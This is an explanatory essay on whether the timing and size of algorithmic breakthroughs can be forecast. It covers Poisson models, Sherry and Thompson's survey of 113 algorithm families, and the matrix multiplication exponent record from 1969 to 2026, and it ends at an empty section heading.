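# Can the timing of algorithmic breakthroughs be forecast from their history?

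## What it means to forecast a breakthrough

An algorithm is a finite list of exact instructions for solving a problem, such as putting names in alphabetical order or finding the shortest route between two towns. Algorithms that solve the same problem form an algorithm family, and its members can differ enormously in the number of steps they need. Computer scientists have looked for faster algorithms since the 1940s and published what they found, so many problems now have a record series, which is a dated list of the successive best known results. A breakthrough is an entry that reduces the number of steps by an unusually large amount for that problem, while a smaller reduction is called an improvement. Forecasting a breakthrough means using the earlier entries, along with whatever else the forecaster knows, to predict something about later ones.

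Part of the interest in forecasting breakthroughs is practical. Computer chips no longer get faster as reliably as they did under Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, and users will increasingly have to look to algorithms for speed, according to MIT News' *How quickly do algorithms improve*. In 2010 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology wrote in *Designing a Digital Future* that in many areas, gains from algorithms "have vastly exceeded even the dramatic performance gains due to increased processor speed". Its main example came from Martin Grötschel, an optimisation expert in Berlin. A production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and algorithms of 1988 took about a minute in 2003, roughly 43 million times faster. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms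 for about 43,000. On average, algorithms doubled the speed every year, while hardware increased it by a little under 60% a year.

In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) objected that the council had drawn a general conclusion from one kind of software, linear solvers, which find the best plan under a set of linear constraints. Even for that software, whether algorithms improved more than hardware depends on the period. *Progress in mathematical programming solvers from 2001 to 2020* puts the average hardware gain at about 20 times. The average algorithmic gain was about 9 times for linear problems and about 50 times for mixed-integer ones, in which some quantities must be whole numbers. Gains differed greatly between problems, and these averages understate the algorithmic gains, but the averages do not support a general claim that algorithms improved more than hardware.

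Others want the answer because of what it might imply about AI. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, reasoned that if the most capable minds are one day software, their intelligence can improve as quickly as their algorithms. The history of ordinary algorithms would then be a clue to the speed of an intelligence explosion, the hypothetical runaway in which AI keeps improving AI. Grace suggested that if algorithms robustly become twice as good in six months to five years, an intelligence explosion might take about that long. The pattern of progress also matters, because large jumps would let one lucky group pull far ahead of its rivals, while steady, predictable progress would make a surprise less likely. Grace considered the analogy loose, because superhuman AI would probably be a more productive researcher than any human and attract more investment, and because the problems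 people choose to write about may be the ones that improved fastest.

### Counting steps

Sherry and Thompson describe a simple method for sorting n file names that takes 0.5(n² + n) steps, or 500,500 steps for 1,000 names. When n is large, n² is much larger than n, so computer scientists drop the n term. They also drop the multiplier of one half and write O(n²). This is the method's asymptotic running time, which describes how the number of steps grows with the size of the input. Under O(n²), doubling the length of the list roughly quadruples the number of steps.

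Merge sort takes fewer steps. It splits the list in half, sorts each half by the same method, and merges the two sorted halves in a single pass. A list of a million items can be halved about 20 times until only single items remain, and each round of merging takes about a million steps, so the total is about 20 million. For a list of n items, the method takes O(n log n) steps, where log n (to base 2) is the number of halvings. The speedup is the old number of steps divided by the new.

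| Items to sort | n² steps | n log n steps | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 1 million | 10 thousand | 100 |
| 1 million | 1 trillion | 20 million | 50,000 |
| 1 billion | 1 billion billion | 30 billion | 33 million |

On a machine that performs a billion steps a second, the slower method takes about 17 minutes to sort a million items, and merge sort takes about a fiftieth of a second. The table also shows that the speedup from a single discovery depends on the input, so anyone who forecasts how large the next breakthrough will be has to specify the input.

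Asymptotic running time leaves out a multiplier called the constant factor, which can reduce or erase a speedup. Suppose that each step of the n log n method took a hundred times as long as a step of the older one. The speedup for a million items would fall from 50,000 to 500, and for a thousand items it would disappear. Something similar happened in matrix multiplication, where Sherry and Thompson knew of no working implementation of the record algorithms from 1990 onwards, because their constant factors are so large. For 65% of the algorithm families in their survey, they could reconstruct full step counts for the first and latest algorithms, and there the gains were nearly the same with the constants included. They add that constants may matter more in the other families, since complicated algorithms are harder to count and more likely to have large constants.

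Some problems also have a lower bound, which is a number of steps that provably no algorithm in a stated model of computation can beat. Take sorting by comparison. A list of n different items can start in any of n! orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), and the algorithm must tell them all apart. Each comparison has two possible results, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2 to the power k orders, and k must be at least log₂(n!). For a million items, that is about 18.5 million comparisons, and merge sort needs at most about 19 million. A forecaster can therefore be certain that no comparison sort will ever improve on merge sort's worst case by more than a few per cent at that size.

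The theorem covers only algorithms that learn the order through comparisons, however. If the items are whole numbers from a small range, counting sort can tally how often each number occurs and write out the sorted list in about 4n steps, without comparing any two items.

### Date, size and average rate

Asking whether anyone can forecast the next breakthrough can mean asking about its date, its size, or the average rate of progress over a decade or more. The maximum subarray problem has a series of record-setting algorithms short enough to show the difference. The problem is to find the run of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest total. Ulf Grenander proposed it in 1977 with an O(n³) algorithm. Within two years, Grenander had an O(n²) method and Michael Shamos had an O(n log n) one, and in 1982 Joseph Kadane reached O(n). The series ends at O(n) because any algorithm has to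 read the whole list.

For a million numbers, the total speedup is a trillion. Sherry and Thompson turn such figures into a yearly rate by taking the t-th root of the speedup over t years and subtracting one. Over the 42 years from 1977 to 2019, that gives an average of about 93% a year. The average is correct but useless as a guide to any particular year, because the whole gain came in the first five years, by 1982. Extending the trend from that point would have given a badly wrong forecast, but a forecaster who knew the lower bound would have correctly predicted no further speedup.

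A forecaster may have some idea of when an advance will come without knowing how large it will be, or the reverse. Firms that sell optimisation software release new versions every so often, so a customer can guess roughly when the next advance will come, but hardly how much it will help with a particular problem. A proven lower bound limits the size of any future gain but doesn't indicate when, or whether, it will come. If the best known algorithm takes n² steps and the lower bound is n log n, then for a million items the remaining gain cannot be much more than 50,000 times, ignoring constant factors.

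Algorithms can improve at a steady average rate even when neither the date nor the size of any single advance is predictable. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown describe a benchmark of 1,892 mixed-integer problems on which commercial solvers doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years, with the hardware held fixed. They attribute part of this steadiness to averaging, since a jump on one problem barely changes an average over nearly two thousand. By contrast, Sherry and Thompson found that improvements within single algorithm families were "large, but infrequent".

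### The Poisson process

The simplest model of infrequent events is the Poisson process. *Some Basic Probabilistic Processes*, a chapter from an MIT course text, defines it by two properties. First, what happens in non-overlapping intervals of time is independent. Second, in a very short interval, the chance of one event is proportional to the interval's length, and the chance of more than one is negligible. The constant of proportionality is the arrival rate, which here is the rate at which new records appear on a problem.

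The formula follows in a few lines. Divide t years into a large number m of equal slices. The chance that nothing arrives in one slice is 1 − (rate × t)/m, and because the slices are independent, the chance that nothing arrives in any of them is that number multiplied by itself m times. As the slices get thinner, the product approaches exp(−rate × t), where exp(x) stands for the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Hence:

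P(at least one advance in t years) = 1 − exp(−rate × t)

If a problem has an arrival rate of 5% a year, the chance of an advance within ten years is 1 − exp(−0.5), or 39%. The chance is 63% within twenty years and 92% within fifty. The median wait, the point at which the chance reaches one half, is about 14 years. The mean wait is longer, 20 years, because a few very long waits raise the average.

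Even if the forecaster knows the rate exactly, as these figures assume, the date of the next advance is very uncertain. There is a 90% chance that it will come between about one and sixty years from now, a 5% chance that it will come sooner, and a 5% chance that it will come later. Under the same model, the total number of advances across many problems is fairly predictable. A hundred independent problems, each with a rate of 5% a year, should yield about 50 advances in a decade, and the actual count will usually fall between 36 and 64.

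The model has what the MIT text calls the "no-memory" property. If the record has already stood for thirty years, the expected further wait is still 20 years and the chance of an advance in the next ten is still 39%. As long as the rate really is 5%, a long wait makes an advance neither more nor less likely. In practice nobody knows the rate, so a long wait is evidence about what it is. Twenty years without an advance have a probability of 37% if the rate is 5%, and 82% if it is 1%, so such a wait should shift a forecaster's belief towards the lower rate.

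The constant rate seems to fit the resolution of mathematical conjectures. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes a collection of notable conjectures from Wikipedia, with the dates they were posed and, for those since resolved, the dates they were settled. The share still open falls nearly exponentially with age, with a half-life of 117 years, which corresponds to an arrival rate of about 0.6% a year, or a 6% chance per decade. This is a rough base rate (a first forecast from comparable past cases). People may remember an old conjecture because somebody solved it, or a hard one because nobody could, and either tendency distorts the curve. The comparison with algorithms is also limited because a conjecture needs settling only once, while the record for an algorithm can be broken repeatedly.

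### What would count against the model

If advances came at regular intervals, a long wait would mean that the next one was near, and the Poisson model would be wrong in a way that helps forecasters. If they came in clusters, a fresh advance would be a reason to expect another soon. Karsai and Jo (2024), in *Measuring and Modeling Bursty Human Phenomena*, set out a standard measure of this, the burstiness parameter:

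B = (σ − μ) / (σ + μ)

Here μ is the mean of the waits between events and σ is their standard deviation, which measures how much they vary. Perfectly regular events have σ = 0, so B = −1. A Poisson process has σ = μ, so B = 0, and extreme clustering pushes B towards 1. Karsai and Jo report a value of 0.91 for one Wikipedia contributor's history of more than a million edits.

No record series in algorithms is close to that length, and short ones are hard to interpret. With only four waits, even the most extreme clustering possible gives B = 0.27. Karsai and Jo supply a corrected formula that restores the full scale for short sequences, but it can't make up for the missing data. Judging by eye is even less reliable, because purely random events look clustered. At a rate of 5% a year, 22% of waits are shorter than five years and 14% are longer than forty. Two advances in quick succession followed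 by decades without another are therefore quite consistent with the model.

Real clustering can also have different causes. One discovery may trigger another by supplying the technique for it, or the arrival rate itself may vary, as it would if more people took up a problem or got better tools. *Maximum entropy temporal networks* (2025) shows that a varying rate is enough to produce a positive B even when no event influences another. A forecaster would therefore watch the latest result if discoveries trigger one another, but the people and tools at work on the problem if the rate is changing.

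Triggering and a change in the arrival rate may both have occurred in mathematics in the summer of 2026. Quanta Magazine (2026) reported that within days of one influential result, other important problems had been solved with related techniques, which looks like triggering. On August 1, OpenAI announced ten more advances by Astra, an AI model it had not yet released, including solutions to three problems posed by Paul Erdős. Many mathematicians spoke of a phase transition in what AI models can do. If they are right, the arrival rate has jumped, and an estimate based on earlier decades would be far too low.

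## How often 113 textbook problems got faster algorithms

A base rate for algorithmic advances has to come from many record series, chosen without regard to how well each one turned out. Sherry and Thompson made the first broad collection of this kind. They picked 11 subfields, including cryptography, databases, robotics and bioinformatics, from the syllabuses of 20 leading computer science departments, and took one textbook per subfield for each decade since the 1960s. Some subfields had no textbooks in the early decades, so the total came to 57. They included a problem if one of these books discussed it and at least one research paper addressed it. The second condition removed teaching exercises such as the Tower of Hanoi.

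Sherry and Thompson used more than 1,137 research papers to reconstruct the histories of 113 algorithm families, which average eight algorithms each. They counted an algorithm as an advance only if it lowered the family's best asymptotic running time on the worst possible input, but any reduction was enough, even from n^2.9 to n^2.8. Most algorithms did not qualify. The 276 that did include the first in each family, which leaves 163 later advances, or 1.44 per family.

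The count leaves out approximate algorithms, quantum algorithms, parallel algorithms (which split work across several processors), savings in memory, and most methods for special cases. Some of these omissions matter a great deal to users. The travelling salesman problem, for example, is to find the shortest round trip through a set of stops. Li, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress*, report that an exact solution for 85,900 stops took 136 years of processor time, while an approximate method can handle 100,000 stops in minutes if the user accepts a route up to one and a half times as long as the shortest.

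The worst-case rule has a similar effect, because an advance that speeds up typical inputs but not the worst case would not appear in the dataset. Kadane (2023) points out in *Two Kadane Algorithms for the Maximum Sum Subarray Problem* that people had long used linear programming successfully on very large problems despite its poor worst case.

### Yearly rates of improvement

For each family, Sherry and Thompson take the speedup from the first algorithm to the best one known and convert it to a yearly rate:

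yearly rate = speedup^(1/t) − 1

t is the number of years since a family's first algorithm, or since 1940 if that algorithm is older. Without the 1940 cutoff, methods known since ancient Greece would have rates close to zero. Three families had running times too different in form to compare, which left 110. Sherry and Thompson measured hardware progress with SPECInt, a benchmark of processor speed, from 1978 to 2017.

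| Input size | Yearly rate of the median family | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

The median family improved faster than hardware only on inputs of at least about 1.06 trillion items. But few families are close to the median. Just under half improved little or not at all, even on large inputs, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year.

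The families in the fastest group mostly went from exponential to polynomial running time. An exponential method might take 2^n steps for n items, so each extra item doubles the work. With 100 items, a machine that performs a billion steps a second would need about 40 trillion years. A cubic method, taking n³ steps, would need a thousandth of a second. Sherry and Thompson give the example of optimal binary search trees, structures for looking up stored items quickly. Two papers from 1971 cut the time needed to build them from exponential to n log n.

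The rates rise with input size for the same reason merge sort's speedup does. Algorithms for the maximum subarray problem improved by an average of 39% a year for a thousand numbers, 93% for a million and 168% for a billion, though all three rates describe the same few discoveries. Nearest-neighbour search, which finds the stored point closest to a given one, became 15 times faster for a hundred items and about 4 million times faster for a hundred million.

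How much a family can improve also depends on its first algorithm. About 31% of families began with an exponential algorithm, 50% with a polynomial one that was quadratic or worse, and 19% with one that was n log n or better. If a family starts at n log n and its algorithms must read the whole input, the most it can gain is a factor of log n, or about 20 for a million items.

Some of the families with no measured progress did have theoretical advances. Going from 2^(2n) steps to 2^n, for example, cuts the number of steps by a factor of 2^n, but no computer could finish either calculation for a billion items. Sherry and Thompson set the effective gain to zero in such cases.

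Hardware improved much more smoothly than algorithms over the same decades. Leiserson and colleagues had already contrasted the two in 2020 in *There's Plenty of Room at the Top*, a study of where computing speed will come from after Moore's law. In the abstract, reproduced in Mytton's *Paper notes*, they predict that gains from software, algorithms and hardware design will be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic" and subject to diminishing returns.

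### The maximum subarray problem

Two people who were there later described how the maximum subarray problem got its linear algorithm. Grenander, at Brown University, was looking for patterns in digitised images and simplified the task to finding the run with the largest sum in a single row of numbers. The cubic method adds up every run from scratch. The quadratic method keeps a running total, so extending a run by one number takes one addition. Shamos's n log n method cuts the list in half, finds the best run in each half in the same way, and compares both with the best run that crosses the cut.

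Kadane's linear method reads the list once. In the version that the computer scientist Jon Bentley published, the program tracks the best total of any run ending at the current number. It resets that total to zero whenever it turns negative, because removing a beginning with a negative sum always increases a run's total. For the list 3, −5, 4, −1, 2, the tracked totals are 3, 0, 4, 3 and 5, and the answer is the largest, 5.

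Mu, in *The Maximum Segment Sum Problem*, quotes Bentley's recollection of how these methods arose. Shamos designed the n log n method overnight in 1977, and both he and Bentley thought it was probably the best possible. According to Kadane, a statistician, they were trying to prove this and having difficulty. A few days after designing the method, Shamos described the problem at a Carnegie Mellon seminar, and Kadane, who had never heard of it, found the linear algorithm within a minute. Days before that seminar, two specialists who had just studied the problem closely would have given poor odds on a further advance.

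Algorithm Wiki's *1D Maximum Subarray (Maximum Subarray Problem)*, an entry in the group's public database, dates Shamos's method to 1978 and Kadane's to 1982, a gap of four years. Bentley remembered a gap of a few days. The difference hardly affects an average over 42 years, but it would badly distort any test of whether advances come in clusters. Bentley may also have misremembered, having written the account about five years after the seminar.

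After Kadane's method, Algorithm Wiki lists two more linear algorithms, from 1982 and 1989, and a parallel one from 1995 that uses many processors to finish in time proportional to log n. Sherry and Thompson's rules exclude the parallel method.

Actual running times show a much smaller gain than the formulas. For 100,000 numbers, Bentley's first program takes fifteen days and the last one takes five milliseconds, according to O'Reilly's *Algorithm Design Techniques*, an excerpt from Bentley's book. The last program is therefore about 260 million times faster, while the asymptotic running times imply 10 billion. Constant factors of this size matter in practice, but they have less effect on the yearly rate of improvement, which falls from 73% to 59%.

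### From a yearly chance to a forecast

Sherry and Thompson also estimated how often families move between complexity classes, which are broad bands of running time such as linear, n log n, quadratic and cubic. Running times that fall between two classes count as the slower one, so n^2.7 is cubic. For a move from class a to class b, the yearly chance is:

p(a→b) = (1/T) × the sum over T years of (families that moved from a to b that year / families that could have moved)

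The families that could have moved are those in class a at the end of the previous year, plus any that entered it during the year, since a family can move twice in one year. For example, the maximum subarray problem got both its cubic and its quadratic algorithm in 1977.

From 1940 to 2019, the average chance of a move from cubic to quadratic was 1.55% a year. If that rate holds and each year is independent, as in a year-by-year version of the Poisson process, the chance of at least one such move in ten years is 1 − 0.9845^10, or about 14%. It reaches 50% after about 45 years. The calculation gives a usable probability, but the 90% interval for the date runs from about 3 to 190 years from now, which is too wide to be useful.

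Moves from quadratic to linear time were rarer, at 0.5% a year. That implies a 5% chance within ten years and a median wait of nearly 140 years. *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, an earlier draft by Sherry and Thompson, used the same number of textbooks and papers but divided the problems into 128 families. It put the yearly chance of such a move at 0.41%, which makes the median wait about 170 years. The median yearly rates of 6%, 15% and 28% were the same in both versions. How researchers group problems can therefore change the forecast for a rare kind of advance by decades without changing the median rates.

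The formula also gives every year equal weight, including years when the class had few families. Suppose one of five cubic families improved in an early year and one of forty in a later year. The yearly chances are 20% and 2.5%, and their average is 11%. Dividing the two advances by all 45 opportunities gives 4%. Rates that average over years can therefore depend heavily on the early decades, when the dataset was small.

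The 1.55% covers only one kind of improvement to a cubic algorithm. It excludes a jump straight from cubic to n log n, which counts as a different move, and a step from n^2.9 to n^2.8, which doesn't count as a move at all. The chance of any advance on a cubic algorithm is therefore higher than 1.55%. The dataset also defines n as the size of the whole input. The ordinary method for matrix multiplication is cubic in the number of rows, but it takes n^1.5 steps in this dataset because n is the number of entries in the matrix.

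### Why the pool is easier to forecast than its members

The 163 advances came over about 80 years, at roughly two a year. If that rate held and the advances were independent, the next decade would bring about 20, and the actual number would usually fall between 12 and 29. An average family would have about a 1.8% chance of an advance each year and a 17% chance of at least one in the decade. A forecaster could therefore be fairly confident that several families would improve, but would have almost no idea which ones.

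The pool is more predictable than a single family because random variations in independent families partly cancel out. In a Poisson process, the typical error in a count is the square root of the expected number. For 20 expected advances, the typical error is about 4.5, or 22% of the expected number. A single family has 0.18 expected advances in a decade, so its typical error is about 0.42, more than twice the expected number.

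The calculation assumes a steady rate, but the rate has fallen. *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds* (Liu, 2021), a thesis from the same MIT group, reports that 33% of the families known in the 1970s improved during that decade. The share then fell steadily, to 7% in the 2010s. At a constant 1.8% a year, about 19 of the 113 families would be expected to improve in the 2010s. Only about eight did, and chance alone would rarely produce so few. A forecast based on the 1970s rate would have predicted improvements in nearly five times as many families as actually improved.

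Random scatter shrinks as the pool grows. An error in the rate does not shrink, because it affects every family at once.

### The slowdown after the 1970s

Progress on exact algorithms peaked in the 1970s. Besides making advances on older problems, researchers opened 23 new algorithm families in that decade. Sherry and Thompson suggest several reasons for the later decline. Some families may have reached their lower bounds, or researchers may have found the easy advances first. Approximate algorithms may also have drawn attention away from exact ones, although slow progress on exact algorithms could instead have pushed researchers towards approximation.

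Liu tested the first explanation by collecting lower bounds for all 113 families. In 64% of them, the best algorithm already matched the lower bound, so no further asymptotic gain was possible. Another 15% had a small gap left, and four families still had room for an exponential gain. This suggests that the slowdown happened partly because many problems already had asymptotically optimal algorithms. Later papers from the group differ on the share of optimal families. Rome, Lynch and colleagues (2025) repeat the 64% in *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?*, while Li and colleagues put it at around half.

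A rough calculation suggests that families reaching their limit explain only part of the decline. If 36% of families still have room to improve, perhaps 40% had room at some point in the 2010s. The 7% that improved in that decade would then be about one in six of those that could. In the 1970s, one in three of all known families improved, a total that includes any already at their limit. Advances therefore seem to have become less frequent even among problems with room left, as one would expect if the remaining advances are harder to find or fewer people are looking for them.

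There is good evidence that researchers' attention moved. According to Li and colleagues, work on exact serial algorithms peaked in the 1970s and work on parallel algorithms in the 1980s, while work on approximate algorithms is still growing. Approximate algorithms have brought asymptotic gains on roughly 8 to 12% of the problems in each decade since the 1970s, so in the 2010s a problem was at least as likely to get a better approximate algorithm as a better exact one. But approximation can't have replaced exact work everywhere, because Li and colleagues found relevant approximate algorithms for only 28 of 118 problems, and significant gains for about a fifth.

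Rome and colleagues found that only 14% of the papers introducing new algorithms analysed how much memory the algorithms needed. Nearly 80% of families have had no asymptotic reduction in memory since their first algorithm. Neglect is not the only explanation, because many first algorithms already used little memory. Still, without predicting a date, Rome and colleagues identify ten families as likely to improve once researchers focus on them, because similar problems have improved after such work.

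A slow period can also end. New algorithms for maximum flow, the problem of sending as much as possible through a network, used to appear once or twice a year, according to CDRinfo's *Researchers Efficiently Solve The "Max-flow" Network Analysis Problem*. The pace slowed as people came to understand the problem better, until researchers at MIT, Yale and the University of Southern California announced a much more efficient method. A series of records doesn't show whether a problem went twenty years without improvement because people left it alone or because their attempts failed.

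### How far the rates can be trusted

Pooling unlike problems distorts long forecasts the most. Suppose that half of all cubic families can never improve and the other half each have a 3.1% chance of improving each year. The average is still 1.55%, and a randomly chosen family still has about a 14% chance of improving within ten years. Over a century, the pooled rate implies a 79% chance, but the true figure would be about 48%. There would also be no median wait, which the pooled rate puts at 45 years, because the chance of improvement would never quite reach one half.

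Looking up the lower bound first would fix this, but the proof often comes long after the algorithm. Liu describes matrix chain multiplication, the problem of finding the order for multiplying several matrices that takes the least computation. It got an n log n algorithm in the early 1980s, and the matching lower bound followed in 1991. Sequence alignment, which measures how many edits turn one string of letters into another, has had a quadratic algorithm since at least 1968. In 2015, two teams showed that no substantially faster method exists, assuming the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed but unproven conjecture. During those 47 years, a forecaster using the pooled rate would have given a linear algorithm a 5% chance of being found each decade.

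About 15% of the lower bounds in Liu's survey depend on such conjectures, including all those proved after the 2000s. Many of the 64% are therefore optimal only if the conjectures are true. Liu also treats every NP-hard problem as optimal once its best algorithm is exponential. NP-hard problems have no polynomial algorithm unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, but their exponential algorithms can still improve from 2^n steps to 1.5^n, a large gain on moderately sized cases. An unproven belief that an algorithm is optimal is weaker still. For example, OpenAI's algorithms of October 2026 undercut the n log n time that was believed optimal for integer multiplication.

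Selecting problems from textbooks biases estimates of progress, perhaps in different directions for the past and the future. Textbook problems are probably better studied than most, as Liu notes, so more of the possible progress on them has already happened. Their past rates may overestimate progress on an obscure problem, while their recent rates may underestimate progress on a new problem that many people have just started studying. Textbook authors may also favour problems with an elegant fast solution, which would raise the historical average further. The two recent surveys can't settle this, because they use nearly the same list. Rome and colleagues added five families after clearing up ambiguities in the classification, and Li and colleagues kept the resulting 118.

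Constant factors seem to be a smaller concern for most of the dataset. Only 11% of the papers stated the full number of steps, so Sherry and Thompson reconstructed the counts from the published descriptions where they could. In the 65% of families where this worked for both the first and the last algorithm, including the constants barely changed the measured gains. In families that went from exponential to polynomial time, the constants fell by 28% on average. The effect of constants in the other 35% of families remains uncertain, and these probably include many of the most complicated algorithms. For those, a forecast of the next asymptotic advance may be of little use in predicting when programs will run faster.

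## Matrix multiplication, 1969 to 2026

Matrix multiplication has a record series long enough to examine entry by entry. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. To multiply two matrices with n rows and n columns, the schoolbook method takes each row of the first and each column of the second, multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results. The answer has n² entries and each one needs n multiplications, so the method takes n³ multiplications in all. (Here n is the number of rows, not the size of the whole input as in the survey of 113 families.)

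The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the smallest power of n that the number of operations for multiplying two n × n matrices can reach or come arbitrarily close to. The schoolbook method shows that ω is at most 3, and ω is at least 2 because any algorithm has to write out the n² entries of the product. Each record in the series is a proof that ω is no larger than some number.

### Seven multiplications instead of eight

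The schoolbook method multiplies two 2 × 2 matrices with eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. *Fast Matrix Multiplication* (Ambainis, Filmus and Le Gall, 2014) gives his method in full. The right-hand column below works through an example, multiplying the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the matrix with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8).

| | Product | Example |
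|---|---|---|
| P1 | (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂) | 5 × 13 = 65 |
| P2 | (a₂₁ + a₂₂)b₁₁ | 7 × 5 = 35 |
| P3 | a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) | 1 × (−2) = −2 |
| P4 | a₂₂(b₂₁ − b₁₁) | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| P5 | (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂ | 3 × 8 = 24 |
| P6 | (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂) | 2 × 11 = 22 |
| P7 | (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂) | (−2) × 15 = −30 |

Additions and subtractions then give the answer. The top right entry is P3 + P5 = 22, which matches the schoolbook calculation, 1 × 6 + 2 × 8 = 22. The other three entries are P1 + P4 − P5 + P7 = 19, P2 + P4 = 43 and P1 − P2 + P3 + P6 = 50.

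Strassen's formulas use one fewer multiplication but more additions. They also work when the entries are themselves matrices, and the saving matters much more there than for single numbers, because large matrices take much less work to add than to multiply. A matrix with 1,024 rows can be cut into quarters ten times, so Strassen's method needs 7^10, or about 282 million, multiplications, while the schoolbook method needs 8^10, or about 1.07 billion. Each doubling of n multiplies the work by 7. If the work grows as n^ω, each doubling multiplies it by 2^ω, so 2^ω = 7 and ω = log₂ 7, or about 2.807.

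### The record

Most of the bounds below come from the list in *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (Zadeh, 2026). Ambainis and colleagues give the more exact figure for 2012. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) gives the entry for August 2026, and *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (Zhou, 2026) gives the last two entries.

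| Year | Result by | ω is at most | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Strassen | 2.807355 | 0.193 |
| 1978 | Pan | 2.796 | 0.011 |
| 1979 | Bini, Capovani, Romani and Lotti | 2.7799 | 0.016 |
| 1981 | Schönhage | 2.522 | 0.258 |
| 1982 | Romani | 2.517 | 0.005 |
| 1982 | Coppersmith and Winograd | 2.495548 | 0.021 |
| 1986 | Strassen | 2.479 | 0.017 |
| 1990 | Coppersmith and Winograd | 2.375477 | 0.104 |
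| 2010 | Stothers | 2.37369 | 0.0018 |
| 2012 | Vassilevska Williams | 2.3728642 | 0.0008 |
| 2014 | Le Gall | 2.3728639 | 0.0000003 |
| 2021 | Alman and Vassilevska Williams | 2.3728596 | 0.000004 |
| 2023 | Duan, Wu and Zhou | 2.371866 | 0.0010 |
| 2024 | Vassilevska Williams, Xu, Xu and Zhou | 2.371552 | 0.0003 |
| 2025 | Alman and five others | 2.371339 | 0.0002 |
| August 2026 | Dupont and colleagues | 2.371177 | 0.0002 |
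| September 2026 | OpenAI | 2.258 | 0.113 |
| October 2026 | OpenAI | 2.25 | 0.008 |

The sources disagree on some details. Ambainis and colleagues put Stothers's bound at 2.3730, a difference of over a third of the whole step. Dates are also uncertain, because results circulate before they are published. Alman and Vassilevska Williams posted their record in October 2020 (Quanta Magazine, 2021), but Zadeh lists it under 2021. *A Refined Laser Method and Faster Matrix Multiplication* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2024), the journal version, came out four years after the preprint.

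Between 1978 and 1990 the bound on the exponent fell by 0.43. It then did not change for twenty years, and from 2010 to August 2026 it fell by 0.0043. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released two bounds together, which lowered it by another 0.121, about 28 times the total reduction of the previous 35 years. For a matrix with a million rows, ignoring constant factors, all the work from 1991 to August 2026 cut the number of operations by about 6%, while the October result cut it by a factor of five. The October result was the third largest advance in the series, after Schönhage's and the first of Strassen's.

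### How one idea leads to many small steps

The larger advances came from new ideas. Bini and colleagues allowed formulas that are slightly wrong, with an error that can be made as small as one likes and removed at the end. Schönhage then found that computing several unrelated products together can be cheaper than computing them one at a time. In the example that Ambainis and colleagues give, one product needs 16 multiplications and the other 9, which makes 25 separately. With a vanishing error, 17 are enough for both. Schönhage proved that any such saving limits the exponent, in this case through

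16^(ω/3) + 9^(ω/3) ≤ 17

With ω = 3 the left side would be 25, so ω has to be smaller. Solving the inequality gives ω < 2.55, and better examples of the same kind lowered the bound to 2.522.

Strassen's laser method of 1986 extended this to products that share variables. It starts from a tensor, a three-dimensional array of numbers that describes a calculation. The tensor must take few multiplications to compute and consist of several small matrix products of this kind. The method multiplies the tensor by itself many times, sets some variables to zero so that the remaining products share none, and applies Schönhage's inequality to them. Coppersmith and Winograd found a much better starting tensor, which gave an exponent of 2.3872. Starting from the square of that tensor, they got 2.3755.

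The next three records came from higher powers of the same tensor, as *Limits on All Known (and Some Unknown) Approaches to Matrix Multiplication* (2018) describes. The fourth power gave 2.3730, the eighth 2.3728642, the sixteenth 2.3728640 and the thirty-second 2.3728639. The gain from each doubling shrank from 0.0117 to 0.0000001.

Part of the reason for the twenty-year gap is that the third power gives no improvement, and the fourth was too complicated until researchers could automate the calculation. Anyone who had tried the third power in the 1990s would have had little reason to try the fourth.

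In 2023 Duan, Wu and Zhou found that the laser method discarded usable combinations of the small products. Recovering them led to a new series of refinements, which also got smaller while taking more effort. Dupont and colleagues had to optimise about 7 million parameters, compared with about 25,000 for the previous record. They gained 0.000097 with a better optimisation method, and AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind AI system that rewrites and tests programs, raised the gain to 0.000162. Zadeh then gained another 0.000018 in a paper dated 6 October 2026, the day OpenAI released its bounds.

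### Whether the limits of the laser method predicted the plateau

In November 2014, when the record exponent was 2.3728639, Ambainis and colleagues proved that higher powers of the Coppersmith–Winograd tensor, analysed in the usual way, could never give 2.3725. The approach behind every record since 1990 could therefore lower the exponent by less than 0.0004. They also proved a limit of 2.3078 for a wider class of variants. In 2018, Alman showed in *Limits on the Universal Method for Matrix Multiplication* that even a far more general method could not get below 2.16805 with these tensors.

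The narrow limit predicted progress well for most of the following decade. The only new record, by Alman and Vassilevska Williams, lowered the bound on the exponent by about 0.000004, and they noted that the 2.3725 limit still applied to their refined method on the tensor they used. Duan, Wu and Zhou then lowered the bound to 2.371866. They recovered lost combinations in a way that the theorem does not cover, so their result did not contradict it.

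A forecaster in 2014 could therefore be certain that one line of work was nearly finished, but the theorem gave no probability that someone would find another. The known alternatives looked poor. *Bounds on complexity of matrix multiplication away from Coppersmith-Winograd tensors* (2021), a search for other starting tensors, reached only 2.431. The wider limits were too loose to help, since a limit of 2.3078 left room for about fifteen times as much progress as researchers made between 1990 and August 2026.

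### From polynomials to 9/4

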